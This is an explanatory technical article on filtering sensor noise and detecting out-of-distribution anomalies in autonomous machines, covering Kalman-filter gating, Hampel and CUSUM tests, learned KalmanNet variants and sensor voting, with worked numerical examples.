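# Filtering noise and detecting out-of-distribution anomalies in AI systems with many sensors

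## What the two demands are and why designers make them

An AI system such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or an aircraft landing aid may combine readings from cameras, laser range-finders, wheel counters, thermometers and satellite positioning. Software uses the readings to estimate what surrounds the machine and then to choose an action. Designers make two demands of this software. It should ignore input that makes no difference to the task, and it should report events that nobody planned for.

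The two demands conflict because software usually meets both by measuring how far a new reading differs from a model of normal readings. It can then discard the difference or raise an alarm. The size of the difference does not show which response is right. If a range-finder's reading suddenly drops from ten metres to nine and a half, the cause may be a stray reflection or somebody's leg. The system therefore needs a way to discard what does not fit its model without discarding the event it should report.

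Designers cannot give up either demand. A delivery robot that halts at every flicker in its sensor readings won't complete its deliveries, and one that never halts will eventually hit something. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two problems for neural networks. A detector lowers the system's availability, meaning its readiness to deliver a correct service, when it rejects valid input, and lowers the system's safety when it lets errors through.

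### Noise, irrelevant input, faults and events

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) uses a delivery vehicle on a factory floor as its running example. Suppose the vehicle is standing still ten metres from a wall and its range-finder returns 10.02, 9.97 and 10.01 metres. The wall has not moved, so the scatter is noise, which is variation that comes from the measuring process and not from the thing measured. If the camera then records that somebody has painted the wall green, that is irrelevant input, which is accurate but has no bearing on what the vehicle should do. If the camera's mount later works loose and the images blur, that is a sensor fault. If a large unknown object blocks the vehicle's narrow route across the yard, that is an unexpected event.

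| | Is the reading accurate? | Does it matter for the next action? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (scatter in the range) | Nearly | No | Estimate the true value |
| Irrelevant input (green wall) | Yes | No | Ignore it |
| Sensor fault (blurred camera) | No | Yes, if the vehicle relies on the camera | Stop trusting that sensor |
| Unexpected event (blocked route) | Yes | Yes | Report it and change the plan |

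The distinctions are less firm than the table suggests. A green wall matters a lot to a vehicle that navigates by wall colour. The object in the yard may be an empty cardboard box or a windblown plastic bag, and Marron and colleagues suggest that the vehicle check by looking up similar images or pushing the object slightly. An event can therefore become nearly irrelevant once the vehicle has investigated it. Relevance depends on what the machine is about to do, so sensor data alone cannot determine it.

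An anomaly is any reading, or pattern of readings, that departs from what is normal for the system, whether the cause is a fault or an event. Either can also produce a residual, the difference between a reading and the value a model predicted for it. If the model predicts 10.00 metres and the range-finder returns 9.40, the residual is −0.60 whether a person has stepped in front of the vehicle or the range-finder has begun to fail.

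### Why nobody can list the events in advance

Designers cannot list every event beforehand, so a system cannot decide what to report just by looking events up. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) explains why. It separates known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, the aspects that its models do not capture at all. The vehicle's exact distance from the wall is a known unknown, because the software has a variable for distance and can attach a probability to each value. The object in the yard is an unknown unknown if no variable stands for anything like it. On Dietterich's account, AI research began with fully known worlds such as chess and the blocks world, turned to probability around 1980 to handle known unknowns, and by 2017 had to deal with what its models omit.

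Why not build a complete model? Partly because the list never ends. A car needs fuel and battery power to start, and it also needs there to be no potato in its tail pipe. Philosophers and AI researchers call the impossibility of listing every precondition of an action the qualification problem; the impossibility of listing every consequence is the ramification problem. Dietterich adds a statistical reason, which would hold even if somebody could finish the list. Roughly,

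error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ size of the training data,

so a model of everything would need an extremely large training set. This bears directly on the conflict between ignoring and reporting. Leaving things out is what allows a model to learn from a finite amount of data, and each omission is a place where an unknown unknown can turn up.

Dietterich's own group at Oregon State University ran into the problem when it trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test images from those groups, but real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system had to classify a twig as one of the insects. The researchers then tried letting the system abstain when its confidence was low. At the confidence threshold where the two error rates were equal, it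 rejected more than 20 percent of the insects from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20 percent of the foreign objects.

That test used low confidence as an anomaly score, a number that rises as input looks less normal. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that raise one. In another of the group's tests, a detector treated the letters A and B as normal and had to flag C to Z as novel. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters, it needed a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. These figures are nine years old and are a poor guide to current detectors, but they show how catching anomalies conflicts with avoiding false alarms when someone has to set a threshold.

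Marron and colleagues make a stronger claim, that unpredicted events will always occur however hard the developers work. They give five reasons:

- People will invent new objects after the system ships, and its owners may not install updates.
- Developers skip some unlikely events to save time and money.
- Successful systems end up in parts of the world that their developers did not consider.
- Rich environments produce exponentially many combinations of actions and variable values, more than any testing tool can analyse.
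- Attackers look for exactly those weaknesses that nobody prepared for.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Developers choose to skip unlikely events, and could cover more of them with a larger budget. An operator can refuse to deploy a machine somewhere strange. But work before launch can at best anticipate some new inventions and some of what determined attackers will do. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, though it hardly needs one to establish that the list will stay incomplete. However, it gives no figure for how often an unlisted event does any harm, which a designer would want when deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

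The same paper defines an object, event or state as unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot connect the two at run time. A cardboard box may be unexpected for the vehicle even though it would surprise no factory worker. Marron and colleagues warn that if the software can record an object only as a member of some class, it may put an unexpected object in the wrong class or drop it altogether. Dietterich's twig went into the wrong class. Dropping an object is arguably worse for anyone who wants an alarm, because later stages then have nothing to examine.

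Marron and colleagues still see a way to handle unforeseen events. They open with motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave and turned round, presumably without a plan for that event. A general rule, such as slowing down when the situation makes no sense, can cover cases that nobody foresaw, provided that the machine can detect such situations.

### What the machine lacks

Whether a system can detect an unfamiliar event depends on what its design lacks. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) starts from the assumptions designers must make because their time and money are limited. A team building a self-driving car for North America, for example, may reasonably train it only to drive on the right. Such assumptions, explicit or implicit, make up the design scope, and the paper sorts what falls outside it into three categories.

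A situation is out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data; data that resemble the training data are in-distribution. The paper's example is a driving system trained on roads where the limit is typically below 100 miles per hour and then tasked with driving far above that. The system still has a speed reading and its features still apply, but the speed falls outside the pattern in its training data.

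Snow causes a different kind of problem for a lane-following camera system that was trained without it. The images still contain useful information, but the system has no features suited to extracting it. Wray and colleagues call this "out of designed-feature scope". Their last category, "out of observation", covers a vehicle that drives near active volcanoes but has sensors that cannot distinguish lava from rock, so it would plan a route around lava exactly as it would around rocks.

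The categories differ in how well their anomalies can be detected. A range check on the speedometer catches the excessive speed. Snow changes the image, so a detector that examines the image might catch it, though one that relies on the lane-follower's own features may miss it. If lava and rock produce the same readings *x*, no detector can distinguish them from those readings, because any anomaly score *A*(*x*) is the same for both, whatever its formula and however much data went into it. Only another sensor, such as one that measures heat, would help.

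Wray and colleagues use their terms slightly inconsistently. Their introduction distinguishes out-of-distribution situations from out-of-design-scope ones and describes the difference as one of quantity, not quality, but their table lists out-of-distribution situations as a category of out-of-design-scope ones. The table's usage, in which "out of design scope" is the broader term, is more convenient. The paper also lists eight requirements for a good response but presents no implementation.

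### Outside the ODD and outside the model

Designers write down some of their assumptions in the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend a system to work. An input can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the whole world as a region W, the ODD as a smaller region C inside it, and the part of the ODD that the model covers as a still smaller region M. Within M, it marks gaps, labelled B, where the model fails even though the data were there.

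Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M, since the model may never have learned it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign, which then falls in a gap B. The car recognises none of these three signs, but the remedies differ. The engineers can keep the car out of China for the first, collect more pictures of the second, and train the model differently for the third. Checking the car's location would detect that it had left Europe but would not help with the rare sign. If a car may drive anywhere, C is the same as W, and every unfamiliar sign becomes a problem of data or of learning.

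Training data can include situations outside the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD includes numerical limits; for example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. Of the 12,212 images in an existing synthetic training set, only 7,868, about 64 percent, met the limits on position and attitude. For a model trained on the full set, the other 4,344 images would be in-distribution even though they fall outside the ODD.

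The reverse mismatch also occurs. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to test images without changing the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. Their ODD monitor checks only position and attitude, so it could not detect any of these changes. The ODD monitor is a runtime monitor, a component that watches a working system and signals when its output should not be trusted. They pair it with a monitor that compares the image with the training data and another that examines the model's internal values for signs of error.

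An alarm that responds only to unfamiliar input also gives the same signal for a fault and an event. Both can cause what Hodge and colleagues call covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), that leaves the relation between input and correct answer, *p*(*y*|*x*), unchanged. The causes they list include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, but also more rain or fog than the designers anticipated.

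A model can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and they show that this set includes some inputs outside the training distribution and excludes some inside it. When they brightened test photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent at factor 1 to 80.4 percent at factor 2, 55.2 percent at factor 3 and 37.9 percent at factor 4. It is unclear at which factor the photographs become out of distribution. An alarm that rejected every photograph at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. The network also got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong.

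Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every out-of-distribution image and no others. Even when those images came from entirely new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of the network's errors. All the errors it missed were on in-distribution images. This is strong evidence that detecting out-of-distribution input and detecting mistakes are separate tasks, at least for image classifiers of this type. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) adds a test of whether the features that the model's answer should depend on are present inside the model. An image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent.

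### What the contingency count proves

Of Marron and colleagues' five reasons, the one about combinations lends itself to arithmetic. Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, begin with a washing machine that has two sensors, one for the weight of the load (light or heavy) and one for how dirty the water is (mild or dirty). That makes four combinations, which they call contingencies, and a thorough tester would try them all. In general, *n* sensors with *s* possible values each, read jointly, give *sⁿ* contingencies. Twenty two-valued sensors give

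2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

If the action that each sensor's reading calls for doesn't depend on the other sensors, a tester can check each sensor separately. The count is then *s* × *n*, or 2 × 20 = 40. Conditions outside the machine multiply both this count and the joint count. Five two-valued conditions, such as day or night, raise the joint count to 33,554,432 and the separate count to 1,280. Any condition that the designers forgot multiplies both counts again when they add it.

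Haug and colleagues sort such omissions into known and unknown unknowns, but use the terms in their own sense. A known unknown is a combination that nobody has tested yet, and an unknown unknown is a condition missing from the table. They add a class for things that any expert would have anticipated, which can still be unexpected for a machine. This class includes the plastic bags that self-driving cars mistake for rocks or deer and the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018.

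How much does the count prove? A million is less frightening than it sounds. A simulator that ran one case per second would finish in about twelve days. The trouble starts with growth: for forty sensors the same simulator would need about 35,000 years, and real sensors return many more than two values. For a colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels, Haug and colleagues arrive at 768¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible readings, a number with nearly 29,000 digits. (By their own rule of multiplication it should be larger still, since three colour channels of 256 levels allow 256³ values per pixel and not 256 × 3.)

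They concede that this figure is "overstated", because nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle that no camera will record. They also point out that experts know which cases are worth testing, and that designers learn from each round of testing. Even with these reductions, they think the number of cases still grows exponentially.

A deeper objection to the count is that designers can know something about combinations they have not tested, because real sensor readings follow regularities. If each of a vehicle's four wheels reports either "turning" or "still", there are sixteen combinations, and in normal driving nearly all readings fall into two of them. Learned models rely on such regularities. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested was right on 93.7 percent of images outside its training set, although nobody had enumerated those images beforehand. The count therefore shows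 that exhaustive testing fails, but not that safe design is impossible. A designer who can say which regularities the system depends on, and can check whether they still hold, can work towards a safe design.

But regularities bring back the original conflict. Suppose three wheel sensors read "still" and one reads "turning". Normal driving rarely produces that pattern, and it should raise an alarm because the wheel may be spinning on oil or its sensor may have failed. A model that has learned the two usual patterns can either flag the odd one or smooth it away as noise. Checking each sensor separately does not help, because either reading is ordinary on its own. Separate checks reduce 1,048,576 cases to 40 by ignoring patterns between sensors, and some faults and events appear only in those patterns. Haug and colleagues favour loosely connected designs, but they accept that somebody must still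 examine how the separate parts perform together.

In a working machine, these choices are made in a sequence that Hogde and colleagues divide into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Information discarded at one stage is unavailable to later ones. Sensors deliver readings, and a noise filter estimates the true values behind them. The software compares sensors with one another, gives weight to the input that matters for the task and scores how unusual the result looks. Then either a threshold triggers an alarm, or a learned decision system (a model trained to choose an action) decides whether to continue, raise an alarm or hand over. If the machine cannot carry on normally, it uses a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person.

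## Removing measurement noise and testing readings that do not fit

Noise removal comes first in that sequence, so it is the first step where a machine can miss an event. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and engineers still use in aircraft, drones and robots. It combines a predicted sensor reading with the actual one, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

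### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Suppose the factory's delivery vehicle is driving towards a wall and measuring the distance with its range-finder. Between readings, the filter stores an estimate *x* of the distance and a variance *P*, the expected squared error of that estimate. The filter processes each new reading *z* in four steps.

1. Predict. The software subtracts the distance *d* that the vehicle should have covered, and adds a variance *Q* for whatever may have gone wrong on the way, such as a slipping wheel: *x*⁻ = *x* − *d* and *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*. If the old estimate was 21.0 m with variance 0.06, *d* is 1.0 m and *Q* is 0.10, the predicted distance is 20.0 m with variance 0.16.
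2. Compare. The residual is *r* = *z* − *x*⁻. A reading of 20.4 m gives *r* = 0.4 m. (Engineers often call this residual the innovation.)
3. Weight. The sensor has its own noise variance *R*, here 0.09. The weight of the reading is *K* = *P*⁻ ÷ (*P*⁻ + *R*) = 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64.
4. Update. The new estimate is *x* = *x*⁻ + *Kr* = 20.0 + 0.64 × 0.4 = 20.256 m, and its variance is *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻ = 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.0576.

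The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24 m, so it is more precise than the prediction (0.40 m) or the sensor reading (0.30 m) alone. The software starts from this estimate, 20.256 m, when it processes the next reading. It can discard the old reading because the estimate already includes the information from it.

A machine with many sensors runs the same steps with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. The main benefit, according to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* in the manual for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, is that the filter tracks how errors in different quantities are correlated. A satellite position can therefore also correct the estimates of velocity, angle and gyroscope error. The manual stresses that the size of each correction depends on the *assumed* ratio between the error in the estimate and the error in the measurement.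 Somebody has to supply *Q* and *R*, and the filter weights readings badly if those numbers are wrong.

The formula for *P* also does not include the reading, so the variance is 0.0576 whether the range-finder returned 20.4 m or an absurd value. A small *P* is therefore not evidence that the readings made sense.

### Gating

The filter described so far accepts every reading. If the range-finder returns 17.0 m instead of 20.4 m, the residual is −3.0 m, the weight is still 0.64, and the estimate drops to 18.08 m. That estimate is wrong whether the reading came from a stray reflection, in which case the wall is still about 20 m away, or from somebody stepping in front of the vehicle, in which case the nearest obstacle is about a metre closer than the estimate.

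Engineers therefore add a gate, a test that each reading must pass before the update. The gate divides the squared residual by the variance that the residual ought to have, which is *S* = *P*⁻ + *R*:

score = *r*² ÷ *S*.

The reading of 20.4 m scores 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64 (the same as its weight, by coincidence). If the noise is Gaussian and the assumed variances are right, the score follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and 99 percent of valid readings score below 6.63. Any reading between about 18.7 and 21.3 m therefore passes. The reading of 17.0 m scores 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36, so the gate rejects it. The 99 percent limit rises to 9.21 when the software tests two measured quantities together, and to 11.34 when it tests three. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) presents a radio positioning method that uses a 99 percent gate of this kind.

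A 99 percent gate also rejects one valid reading in a hundred. This does little harm if the next reading arrives a moment later.

### Why a glitch and a person score the same

A reading of 17.0 m has the same residual, and therefore the same score of 36, whether it comes from a stray reflection or a person, so no limit on the score can separate the two. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as later readings or a second sensor.

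The harm from the rejection depends on what the software does next. Suppose it discards the reading, the person stands still, and the vehicle gets one metre closer with each reading. The next reading is 16.0 m against a prediction of 19.0 m, so the residual is again −3.0 m. Each rejection skips the update, so *P*⁻ grows by 0.10 every time and the score falls slowly, from 36 to 25.7 to 20.0. The gate rejects twelve readings in a row and accepts the thirteenth, when the person is 5 m away and the software has been steering by a predicted distance of 8 m.

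More confidence in the motion model would make things worse. If the designer added a variance of only 0.01 at each step, the gate would reject 111 readings before accepting one, but the vehicle would reach the person after 17.

A valid reading has about two chances in a billion of scoring 36 or more, so the first rejected reading was already strong evidence that the model no longer described the scene. The gate correctly excluded that reading from the estimate of the distance to the wall, but discarding the score as well was a mistake because it threw away that evidence.

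Drones use the MAVLink message format to communicate with ground stations. Its *Common.Message.EstimatorStatus* message carries a test ratio for each kind of measurement, which is the size of the residual divided by its limit. The ratio should normally stay below 0.5. A value above 1.0 means that the filter has rejected a measurement, and under the specification, the user should be told. By that definition, the 17.0 m reading has a ratio of about 2.3. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes similar ratios, which the autopilot logs separately for satellite velocity, satellite position, the barometer and the magnetometer. With good sensors, they typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

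Besides reporting rejected readings, the machine needs a rule for what to do if the rejections continue. PX4, another open-source autopilot, has two modes for handling this with satellite positioning. The default mode is designed for a satellite signal that is generally reliable. If the filter has gone too long without accepting a satellite position and has no other source of position, it resets its estimate to the satellite reading. Dead-reckoning mode is designed for cases where the signal may be lost permanently. It avoids resets while other position or velocity measurements are available, and may label the satellite data faulty.

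If an operator switches satellite positioning on mid-flight while the signal is false, the default mode moves the estimate to the false position, which PX4's manual calls "potentially dangerous". Dead-reckoning mode rejects the false signal. But if the drone's own estimate has drifted too far from a good signal, dead-reckoning mode labels that signal as faulty, whereas the default mode accepts it. Neither mode can detect a false signal while the drone is starting up, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare it with. An operator has to notice the wrong position on the map.

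### Reducing a reading's weight instead of rejecting it

Some filters can give a suspect reading less weight instead of rejecting it. In *NDKF* (2025), a Kalman filter for networks of sensors, a sensor node whose reading fails the gate can either skip the update or multiply its assumed noise variance *R* by a factor greater than 1, which lowers the reading's weight. In *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), when the score for a camera-based estimate of rotation or direction exceeds the 99 percent limit, the filter multiplies the assumed variance by the score divided by the limit.

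In the vehicle example, the factor for the 17.0 m reading is 36 ÷ 6.63 = 5.43, which raises *R* from 0.09 to 0.49 and lowers the weight from 0.64 to 0.25. The estimate moves from 20.0 to 19.26 m. If the reading was a glitch, this introduces an error of 0.74 m that later readings will remove. If it was a person, the second reading moves the estimate much further, and the third passes the gate outright, with the person 15 m away and the estimate at 15.3 m. Under plain rejection, this took thirteen readings. For a machine that might meet people, the faster response seems worth a brief error of 0.74 m.

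The spacecraft filter doesn't apply this rule to tracks of image features. It rejects outright any track whose score exceeds half of a 95 percent limit, a setting its designers found by trial and error in simulation. The chi-square distribution gives a starting limit, but in practice people adjust it until the results look right.

Other filters check each component of a reading separately for outliers. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes one that divides each component of the residual by its standard deviation, marks the component as an outlier if the result exceeds a limit, and adjusts the noise variance accordingly. *NIR-EKF* (2026) derives a simple test on the normalised residual from an explicit probability model of how outliers occur in each dimension. It also notes that earlier methods for several dimensions struggle to balance computing time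 against the risk of discarding valid data. A probability model of outliers cannot eliminate that risk, because it also treats a person in the beam as an outlier.

### How a gate can distort its own settings

Many systems adjust *R* while they run by checking whether the residuals are about as large as expected. A gate biases this check because it removes the largest residuals. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. For two-dimensional readings, the average score should be 2, but among readings that pass a 95 percent gate it is only 1.685, even when every assumption of the filter is correct. A tuning rule based on an average of 2 will therefore underestimate the sensor's noise and lower *R*. That narrows the gate, which then rejects more valid readings.

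A simulation by Or covered 1,200 runs of a tracker following one target for 120 steps. The noise settings were correct at the start, and there were no outliers. The ordinary tuning rule lowered the assumed noise to 0.797 of its true value, and the tracker used 91.0 percent of readings, compared with 93.6 percent for a gate and fixed settings. When the rule compared the scores with 1.685 instead of 2, the assumed noise ended at 1.042 of its true value and the tracker used 93.9 percent of readings.

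In the simulation, the position error was 3.28 without a gate. With a gate, it was 5.44 using fixed settings, 4.89 using the ordinary tuning rule and 4.14 using the corrected rule. The uncertainty ranges of the three gated results overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the correction improves accuracy. There is good evidence that a gate reduces accuracy when there are no bad readings to reject.

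Many trackers also use the reading closest to the prediction when several arrive at once, which has a larger effect. In Or's results, the average score of the chosen reading falls to 0.91 with two candidates inside the gate and to 0.19 with ten. If a range-finder returns two echoes, one from the wall at 20.1 m and one from a person at 17.0 m, a tracker with this rule would follow the wall and drop the person, yet its residuals would be small.

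### The Hampel filter

The Hampel filter uses only neighbouring readings, so unlike the Kalman filter it doesn't need a model of how the measured quantity changes. It takes a short window around each reading and finds the window's median and median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from that median. If the middle reading lies too far from the median, the filter replaces it with the median. A common limit is 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, which is about three standard deviations for Gaussian noise.

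Five readings from a stationary vehicle might be 20.1, 19.9, 17.0, 20.0 and 20.2 m. Their median is 20.0 m, and their distances from it are 0.1, 0.1, 3.0, 0.0 and 0.2 m, so the MAD is 0.1 m and the limit is 0.44 m. The third reading is over the limit, so the filter replaces it with 20.0 m. Averaging the five readings would give 19.44 m, which is 0.56 m below the median.

Using the average and standard deviation to find the outlier would not help here either. The 17.0 m reading inflates the standard deviation to 1.37 m, so it lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the average and passes a three-standard-deviation test. No single reading in a window of five can fail that test, however extreme it is. The median and the MAD change little until about half the readings in the window are bad.

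The Hampel filter works better than averaging when a sensor is mostly accurate but occasionally returns a wildly wrong reading. Averaging is better for ordinary Gaussian scatter. In large windows, a median has about 1.57 times the variance of an average, and the Hampel filter does not smooth ordinary readings because it leaves every reading within its limit unchanged. Engineers can use both, first removing spikes with the Hampel filter and then smoothing with an average or a Kalman filter.

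The window length also determines how long an event must last for the filter to keep it. If a person steps in at 17 m and stays, the window around the first such reading holds two readings of the wall and three of the person. The median is then about 17 m, and the filter keeps the reading. If a leg crosses the beam for only two readings, most readings in the window are still of the wall, and the filter removes both readings of the leg. A centred window of five also delays the output by two readings. If the range-finder rounds its output so coarsely that most readings in a window are identical, the MAD is zero and the filter treats even the smallest change as an outlier.

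### The cumulative-sum test

Small lasting changes can pass all of these tests. Suppose the residuals are repeatedly 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Each one scores 1.5² = 2.25, which is below the threshold of 6.63, so the gate accepts them all. Yet a long run of positive residuals of that size is very unlikely to be noise.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds the evidence up. It keeps a running total *C*, which starts at zero, and with each standardised residual *y* it computes

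*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *y* − *k*).

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating, and the test signals when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, detects changes in the other direction. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, each residual of 1.5 adds 1.0, so *C* reaches 5.0 at the fifth reading and exceeds *h* at the sixth.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets *k* to half the shift that the test should catch. This choice detects a shift of that size soonest among tests with the same average time to a false alarm. The usual default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

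Factories have used such tests for quality control for decades, so good tables exist. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with a test that signals whenever a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The numbers are how many readings each test takes, on average, to signal.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading limit of 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 |
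|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For small shifts, CUSUM is about four times faster than the single-reading test and raises fewer false alarms. For large shifts, the single-reading test is slightly faster, so people often run the two together. According to tables published by SAS, a maker of statistical software, CUSUM takes 5.75 readings on average to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, as in the worked example. If it watches for changes in one direction only, it takes 931 readings on average to raise a false alarm.

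Real residuals scatter, so a shift of 1.5 would eventually push one past the 99 percent gate too, after about seven readings on average, which is not much longer than CUSUM takes. But the gate also rejects about one in a hundred valid readings, so a first rejection is weak evidence of a change.

The published times assume that successive residuals are independent, which a Kalman filter guarantees only while its model is right. A fault is also harder to detect when the filter uses the sensor being tested. If the range-finder begins to read 0.75 m too long, or 1.5 standard deviations, the filter moves its estimate 64 percent of the way towards the false reading, so the next residual is only 0.27 m and the one after that 0.10 m. The CUSUM total climbs to about 1 and then falls back because the filter's estimate now includes most of the error.

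A residual stays steady only if something keeps moving the readings away from the prediction. Wheel slip would have this effect if the vehicle covered 0.52 m per reading while the software predicted 1.0 m. To detect a constant offset in a sensor, the designer has to compute the residuals from a prediction that does not depend on that sensor.

CUSUM can also help detect the person in the path if it receives the residuals before the gate discards them. The 17.0 m reading lies six standard deviations below its prediction, so it adds 5.5 to the downward total and sets off the alarm at once. A glitch would do the same. If the designer caps every standardised residual at 3, a single glitch adds only 2.5, and the total falls back to zero over the next few readings. A person who stays in the path adds 2.5 each time, so the total passes the alarm threshold of 5 at the third reading, when the vehicle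 is 15 m away. The cap therefore lets CUSUM distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting one, but not a person from a jammed range-finder.

### Learned Kalman filters and changing conditions

The methods described so far require *Q*, *R* and the motion model to be known. KalmanNet, which Revach and colleagues published in 2022, removes part of this requirement. It keeps the prediction, comparison and update steps, but uses a recurrent neural network (a network that carries information from one time step to the next) to compute the weight *K*. The network learns from recorded tracks whose true positions are known.

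KalmanNet's convenience makes anomaly detection harder. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) notes that KalmanNet does not carry the variance of its estimate forward and needs neither *P* nor *S*. Without *S*, a designer cannot compute *r*² ÷ *S*, so the gate has nothing to compare the residual with. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) tests a version that also learns variances. This version stayed close to the accuracy of the best possible Kalman filter when the measurement noise differed between training and test, but the learned variances did not always match the actual errors, so a gate that relied on them could be too strict or too lax.

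Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, tested KalmanNet under conditions that change after training. They added a second network that watches a sliding window of KalmanNet's residuals and scores how unreliable the filter has become, from 0 to 1. To train it, they ran KalmanNet on tracks with changing conditions and known true positions, and taught the second network to predict KalmanNet's error from the residuals alone. In operation, when the score exceeds a set level, the software adjusts KalmanNet's weights by one small step in the direction that shrinks the residual, taking a larger step when the score is higher. They call the combination CASA-KalmanNet.

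One test used the real path of a ground robot with artificial position readings. Halfway through each stretch, Zhang and colleagues raised the variance of the measurement noise 500-fold, from 0.01 to 5.0, without giving any of the filters the new value. Errors in such tests are usually reported in decibels, and a drop of ten decibels means the squared error is one tenth as large.

| Filter | Mean squared error (dB) | On an ordinary scale | Training steps while running |
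|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the old noise setting | −4.15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, unchanged after training | 9.12 | 8.17 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, retrained at every reading | −1.12 | 0.77 | 22,200 |
| CASA-KalmanNet | −10.36 | 0.09 | 10,705 |

The unchanged KalmanNet did about 21 times worse than an ordinary Kalman filter with equally outdated settings. Retraining KalmanNet at every reading helped a lot, but it still did worse than the ordinary filter. Retraining it only when the second network detected a problem gave the best result, with about half as many steps. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, an ordinary Kalman filter that re-estimates its noise variance as it runs.

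When the dynamics changed, the learned filters compared less well with a fully informed one. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues altered the matrix that carries position, velocity and acceleration from one step to the next. With a measurement noise variance of 1, the position error was −6.84 dB for the unchanged KalmanNet and −11.61 dB for CASA-KalmanNet, about a third as much squared error. A Kalman filter that received the new matrix at the moment of the change reached −26.52 dB, about a thirtieth of CASA-KalmanNet's squared error. Few machines will receive that information, but the gap shows how much error remained after adaptation.

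The advantage shrinks further when the model is wrong from the start. In a test on the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system, with the lowest measurement noise tested, CASA-KalmanNet reached −14.18 dB after an unannounced rise in process noise, and the continually retrained KalmanNet reached −11.05 dB. When the initial parameters were also incorrect, the figures were −7.31 and −6.94 dB, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

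Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests contain only one change per sequence, and that their method may miss a drift much slower than the sliding window. A large change in the structure of the dynamics would probably require a new model, because the residual is calculated using the old one. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes the same criticism of KalmanNet's successors in general, which cannot run without a usable model of the motion. It proposes learning the prediction step from data too.

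A bigger concern for a machine that must report events is that CASA-KalmanNet's sliding window makes it less sensitive to isolated anomalies, and it responds to lasting ones by retraining until the residuals shrink. A person who stays in the path could therefore become part of what the filter predicts, much as the ordinary Kalman filter absorbed the 0.75 m offset. The second network's score could serve as an alarm before that happens, but the published algorithm uses it only to set the size of the training step and outputs only the position estimate.

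## Comparing sensors to tell a faulty reading from a real event

An odd reading from a single range-finder could come from an obstacle or a failing instrument, and a second sensor can often show which. If a delivery vehicle's camera also shows somebody in the path, the range-finder is probably working. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the sensor that differs may be broken or may be the only one that can detect the event.

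### Voting and the median

Sensors are redundant when they measure the same quantity. Suppose three range-finders point at the same wall and read 20.1, 19.9 and 27.0 m. Their average is 22.3 m, which matches none of them. A voting scheme averages only a majority that agree within some tolerance, say 0.5 m, which gives 20.0 m. Taking the median requires no tolerance and gives nearly the same result, 20.1 m.

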